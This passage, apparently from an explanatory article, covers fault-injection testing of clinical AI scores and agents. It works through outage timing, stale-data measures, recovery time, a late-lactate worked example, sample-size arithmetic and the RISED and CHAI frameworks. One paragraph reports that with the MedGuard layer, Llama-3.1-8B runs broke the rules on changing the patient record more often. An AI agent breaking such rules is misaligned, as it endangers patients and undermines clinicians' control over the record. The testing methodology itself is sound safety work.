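The replay also needs a simulated clock. If the software reads the computer's real clock, results from last month will look a month old, and any shorter age limit will reject them all.

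Testers should first run an unaltered stream twice. If the outputs differ, as they may with a language model, a fault counts as having an effect only if it causes a larger difference than the one between those two runs. Testers should also try changes that ought to make no difference. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) examines whether language models can spot mistakes in the recorded work of other AI agents. The researchers put one clinical error into each altered record, such as the wrong patient or a dose ten times too high. They also made 60 control records with only harmless edits, such as an extra zero at the end of a decimal. A model that objects to the control records is reacting to any change, harmful or not. In a replay, testers could likewise send a lactate of 4.2 as 4.20 and check that the score stays the same.

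Whether a fault has any effect can depend on its timing. A 20-minute loss of the laboratory feed has no effect on a patient with no results due. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) accounted for this by varying faults systematically in simulated insulin systems. Each injection specified the variable to change, its false value, the trigger condition and the duration. The researchers used nine different start times and durations, and the combinations produced 882 injections per patient scenario.

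*MedToolFault and MedGuard* shows that the timing of an outage can reverse a test's result. MedGuard is a layer of software that checks an AI agent's requests to the patient record and retries failed ones. In the standard test, a brief outage could hit one of MedGuard's preliminary checks and end before the agent made its request. When the researchers aimed the outage at the agent's request, one model, GPT-OSS-20B, did 2.75 percentage points worse with MedGuard than without it, although MedGuard had helped it in the standard test.

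Testers also have to decide what to do about faults in parts of the system that a test never uses. *ProFIPy* (2020), a tool for testing software, begins with a fault-free run to find which parts of the program the test reaches, then skips faults anywhere else. That saves time when the aim is to find bugs. In a hospital, though, a data source may go unused in the recorded streams only because the recording was too short. A month of data might not include any patient who needed a rare but important test.

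### What to measure

Testers should calculate sensitivity separately for the period of the fault. Time to detection runs from the start of the fault until the system, or a separate monitor, reports that something is wrong. A system can report a fault quickly but recover from it slowly, so testers should record both detection and recovery times.

The next measure is the share of outputs based on old data. If output $j$ appears at time $t_j$ and uses a value collected at time $c_j$, and the hospital accepts values up to age $A$, the share is

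$$\frac{\text{number of outputs with } t_j - c_j > A}{\text{number of outputs}}.$$

Different inputs need different limits on how old the data can be. A heart rate from six hours ago is of little use for an acutely ill patient, but a six-hour-old creatinine result may be fine.

Testers should count missed and false alerts by comparing the runs with and without the fault, patient by patient. Suppose the system flags 1,200 of 10,000 patients without the fault. With the fault, it loses 300 of those alerts and adds 150 new ones. The total falls only to 1,050, but a quarter of the original alerts are gone. Some of the lost alerts may have been false, so testers should also check them against what happened to the patients.

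*MedToolFault and MedGuard* uses the same paired design. On tasks that an agent completed when there was no fault, it failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs with a fault, depending on the model. Limiting the comparison to those tasks separates the effect of the fault from the agent's general weakness, but it can leave very few cases. Llama-3.1-8B completed only 34 of the 255 tasks when there was no fault, so the researchers also report results for all tasks.

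The study also shows the risk of relying on one overall success rate, which can hide a rise in rule-breaking. MedGuard raised the success rate on the tasks that agents could already do for all nine model set-ups tested. Yet for Llama-3.1-8B, the number of runs that broke the rules on changing the record rose from 125 to 174, out of 202 runs that required a change.

Recovery time is the time from the end of the fault until the output is again, and remains, what it would have been without the fault. Let $d(t)$ be the absolute difference between the scores from the two runs at time $t$, $t_{\text{end}}$ the time when the fault ends, and $\varepsilon$ the largest difference the hospital will tolerate. Recovery time is then

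$$R = \min\{\, r \geq 0 : d(t) \leq \varepsilon \text{ for all } t \geq t_{\text{end}} + r \,\}.$$

The words "for all" are necessary because two scores can cross briefly and separate again. If a replay stops at 24 hours and the scores still differ, the result is "more than 24 hours". Testers should report how many patients have this result instead of leaving them out of the average.

The alerts also have to agree. Scores of 0.59 and 0.61 are almost the same, but with a threshold of 0.60, only 0.61 produces an alert. Muting repeat alerts, as in the Boston sepsis simulation, can also leave the alerts different after the scores have converged.

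### A late lactate result

In this invented case, the score is the patient's current lactate, and an alert stays on the screen while it is above 2.0 mmol/L. The last result, from 06:00, was 1.3. A nurse draws blood at 08:00, and the laboratory measures 1.4, but a stuck interface delays the result until 13:00. Meanwhile the patient gets worse. A bedside analyser with its own connection measures 4.2 in a sample from 12:00, and the result arrives at 12:30. The next result after these two, 3.9, arrives at 18:00.

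The software treats the last result to arrive as the current one. Without the fault, the 08:00 result would have arrived at 09:00. The tolerance is 0.2 mmol/L.

| Time | Event | Lactate used without the fault | Lactate used with the fault | d(t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 | 08:00 result is due | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 12:30 | 12:00 result arrives | 4.2, alert | 4.2, alert | 0 |
| 13:00 | Delayed 08:00 result arrives | 4.2, alert | 1.4, no alert | 2.8 |
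| 18:00 | Next result arrives | 3.9, alert | 3.9, alert | 0 |

At 13:00 the software replaces 4.2 with 1.4 and withdraws a correct alert. The alert returns at 18:00, so the recovery time is five hours.

While the result was missing, $d(t)$ never rose above 0.1, and the harm began when the data came back. This software would pass a test that only deletes the result, one that stops when the fault ends, or one that stops at the first agreement, at 12:30.

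With an eight-hour age limit, the software would not flag the 08:00 value until 16:00, three hours after the alert disappeared.

Choosing the current value by collection time fixes the fault. Suppose result $i$ has collection time $c_i$ and arrival time $a_i$. From the results that have arrived by time $t$ (those with $a_i \leq t$), the faulty software picks the one with the largest $a_i$, while the repaired software picks the one with the largest $c_i$. At 13:00, the repaired software keeps 4.2, collected at 12:00, as the current value and files 1.4, collected at 08:00, in the patient's history. The alert stays on, and the recovery time falls to zero.

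The software must also use the latest version of each result, because a laboratory's correction has the same collection time as the original. A repair that made the software ignore any result collected no later than the current one would fix the lactate fault but lose every correction. Testers should therefore repeat all the injections after a repair, including those the system passed before.

The repaired software also depends on correct clocks. If the bedside analyser's clock were five hours slow, it would stamp the 12:00 sample as 07:00, and the software would again use the 08:00 result of 1.4. The injected faults should therefore include a wrong clock.

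A replay can't show how staff would have acted without the alert. The 18:00 result is in the recording because someone drew blood that evening, perhaps in response to the alert. If the alert had really vanished at 13:00, the next sample might have come much later, so five hours could be an underestimate.

### Why random deletion is too weak

Researchers often test how a model handles missing data by deleting values at random. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) did this with AgentScore in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*. AgentScore uses language models to propose rules for short clinical checklists, and each rule a patient meets adds one point. They built a checklist to predict death in intensive care using data from one hospital and tested it on data from another.

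| AUROC for intensive care mortality | Full data | 10% of inputs dropped | 25% of inputs dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentScore | 0.738 | 0.717 | 0.688 |
| Optimal Checklists, an earlier method | 0.759 | 0.746 | 0.710 |

Losing a quarter of the inputs in scattered gaps lowered the score by 0.05, which looks tolerable and is not much larger than the standard deviation of about 0.03 between repeated runs. This result may not hold when a feed breaks, because that removes a whole group of inputs at once, while scattered gaps leave most of a patient's other inputs in place.

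Another checklist from the same paper shows the difference. It predicts acute kidney injury from four rules and counts a patient as high-risk at two points:

- high creatinine
- low haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells
- an emergency admission with raised blood urea nitrogen, another waste product
- a high ratio of urea nitrogen to creatinine

Every rule in the checklist needs a laboratory result. If each of the three results independently has a 25% chance of being dropped, all three are missing for $0.25^3 = 1.6\%$ of patients. If the laboratory feed fails, all three are missing for every new patient. AgentScore treats a rule as false when its input is missing and the software can't estimate it reliably, so all of those patients score 0, and the checklist can't rank them or flag any of them.

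Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call this treatment of missing inputs conservative. It prevents alerts based on guesswork, but it can only lower a patient's score, as assuming a normal value does in NEWS2.

Random deletion is also as likely to remove an old value as a new one, whereas a delay affects the most recent results, which are usually the most informative about the patient's current state. Because the deleted values never come back, the test can't measure recovery or reveal a fault like the one in the lactate example.

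Studies sometimes overstate how realistic random deletion is. In *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making*, Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues (2026) removed 10%, 20% and 30% of the values from the records of 568 patients under investigation for bladder cancer, with every variable equally likely to lose a value. They suggest that such gaps could represent the loss of a batch of samples, but a lost batch would remove many related values from the same patients at once.

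Bakumenko and colleagues recommend a broader test that also covers gaps related to other recorded data and gaps related to the missing value itself. This would catch some weaknesses that random deletion misses, but it can't test recovery on a static dataset, where missing data never return. Random deletion is still an easy first check, because a model that fails when it loses a random 10% of its inputs will probably also fail when it loses a data feed.

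### How many fault episodes are enough

Suppose a system recovers correctly in all $n$ fault episodes of a test. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, the hospital needs enough episodes to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

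One failure doesn't make the goal impossible, but it raises the number of episodes needed by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Episodes needed with no failures | Episodes needed with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The hospital should fix the number of episodes in advance. If it keeps adding more after each failure until the figures look good, the 95% no longer holds.

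Independence is the harder condition to meet, because if the software mishandles an outage for one patient, it will probably mishandle it for many. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of observations by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of patients per outage and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. Suppose a test has ten outages with 30 patients each, and the correlation is 0.5. The 300 patients then count as about 19 independent episodes. If the test found no failures, it would rule out only failure rates above about 14%, compared with 1% if the patients were independent.

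If software always gives the same output for the same input, repeating one fault on one recorded stream 299 times adds nothing after the first run. The episodes have to differ in their patients, start times, durations and affected sources. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* handles a similar problem by sorting its 255 test tasks into 88 groups that share the same patients and calculating its intervals from the groups.

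A low overall failure rate can also hide a type of fault that always causes a failure. If 290 of 299 episodes are simple gaps and nine are late results in the wrong order, having no failures in those nine rules out only failure rates above about 28% for that type, so each type of fault that matters needs its own target.

### What two testing frameworks cover

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing clinical AI for reliability, inclusivity, sensitivity, equity and deployability before it goes into use. Each test except equity ends in a pass, a fail or "inconclusive", and for the main measures a pass requires the whole 95% confidence interval to be on the right side of a limit. That rule would also suit tests of episodes of missing or late data, because it stops a hospital from treating a small test without failures as proof.

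The reliability test comes closest to fault injection. Testers change how the inputs are recorded without changing what they mean, for example by converting units or diagnosis codes, and count the patients whose alert decision changes. By default, the decision may change for at most 5% of patients on average. Such a test could reveal a badly handled change of units, but for their published results Bellibatlu and colleagues used random noise, which they describe only as a baseline.

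The 5% limit would be too loose for data faults. In the earlier example with 10,000 patients, the fault changed 450 decisions, or 4.5%, with an interval of about 4.1% to 4.9%. That result would pass, even though a quarter of the alerts had disappeared. When alerts are uncommon, the percentage stays low because most patients have no alert to lose.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also describe a permanent loss of inputs. In 2024, a large American health survey dropped its core questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol, two strong predictors of heart disease. A heart disease model built on that year's answers had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.836 for a model built on a different survey that still asked about blood pressure. The 2024 model passed the reliability test but failed another, because moving the alert threshold could change the decision for up to 64.2% of people. The developers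 had trained this model without the missing answers, so the result describes a model that has already adapted to the loss. It doesn't show what happens to a working model when the data first disappear.

RISED does not inject delays or measure recovery. Its speed test allows half a second to process a group of patients, and the heart disease model took 3.5 milliseconds. Software could pass this test just as easily using the previous day's lactate result.

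The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) develops guidance for the use of AI in American health care. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* lists the measures recommended by its working group on decision support, including accuracy, response time, fairness between groups of patients and differences between hospitals. The heading "Stress and Adversarial Scenario Evaluation" covers incomplete or confusing queries, unusual cases and attempts to provoke unsafe advice. A hospital could reasonably run a fault-injection test under that heading, but CHAI sets no benchmark for it and does not say which faults to include. One hospital could therefore pass a system after deleting a few values, while another replayed a full outage.

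None of CHAI's measures covers data age, delay or recovery time. One counts how often clinicians reject an output for safety reasons, which can reveal bad advice but not a missing alert. Many of the measures seem designed for language models that answer clinicians' questions, where the usual problem is an incomplete question. A hospital using a score that runs continuously on laboratory feeds would have to add its own timing measures.

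### What testing can't establish

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone can't show that a critical system is safe enough. If engineers know only that a system has run for $n$ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another $n$ hours without one is about 50%. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

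A ward score does not need to be that dependable. To rule out a failure rate above one per 1,000 fault episodes, a hospital would need 2,995 episodes without a failure, which is feasible with recorded data. But Bloomfield and Rushby consider even targets of this size demanding. The hospital has to sample the conditions the system will meet in use, judge every result correctly, and assume that the future will resemble the past. It can inject only the faults on its list, and a software upgrade may cause one that nobody has listed.

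For conventional software, engineers supplement testing by studying the design. If they are then 95% confident that the system has no faults, they can use $n$ hours without a failure to predict about $10n$ more. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can't reach this confidence for machine learning, because a model's behaviour comes from its training examples and nobody understands its inner workings well enough.

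That objection is weaker for recovery than for prediction. The rule that picks the current lactate is a few lines of ordinary code, and an engineer can prove that it works for every possible order of arrival, provided the timestamps are right. The same goes for age limits and the removal of duplicates. But engineers can't prove in this way how a learned model will score an unusual combination of old, new and missing values.

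For the learned part, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simpler software that checks the system while it runs and steps in when a check fails. For a ward score, one check could be whether the score used the newest result in the record. In the lactate example, this check would fail at 13:00, and the software could withdraw the score and show staff why. The check would work whatever caused the mix-up, so it offers some protection against faults nobody listed.

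They also suggest tracking measures of smaller lapses, called safety performance indicators, as early warnings. A self-driving car that often comes within a metre of pedestrians has a problem even if it has never hit one. The equivalent for a risk score would be the weekly share of outputs based on data older than the limit. Unlike alert rates, this share can rise before any patient goes without a needed alert.

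Runtime checks also have weaknesses. They can't detect a wrong timestamp without another source to compare it with. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about self-driving cars, whose safety checks are useless if the car has misread its surroundings. Late data can also defeat a check. MedGuard confirms that an order has gone through by rereading the record. When the researchers briefly hid a completed order from that reading, all four models they tested with MedGuard failed in all 60 runs.

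A check protects patients only if staff also know what to do when it withdraws a score. Bloomfield and Rushby treat a system's operators as part of it, with weaknesses that engineers have to plan for. Drills can test staff in a way that replaying data does not, and ECRI already advises hospitals to rehearse partial failures.

In a drill, a ward could use a training copy of the record in which the laboratory feed stops without warning. Observers would record how long it takes someone to notice, whom they call, and which patients they check first. After the feed returns, observers would note whether anyone looks for results that arrived late or alerts that should have fired during the gap. Few hospitals could run enough drills to estimate a failure rate, and staff who expect a drill will be more alert than usual. But even one drill can reveal that the night shift has no number to call, or that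 each team thinks another is responsible for turning the alerts back on.
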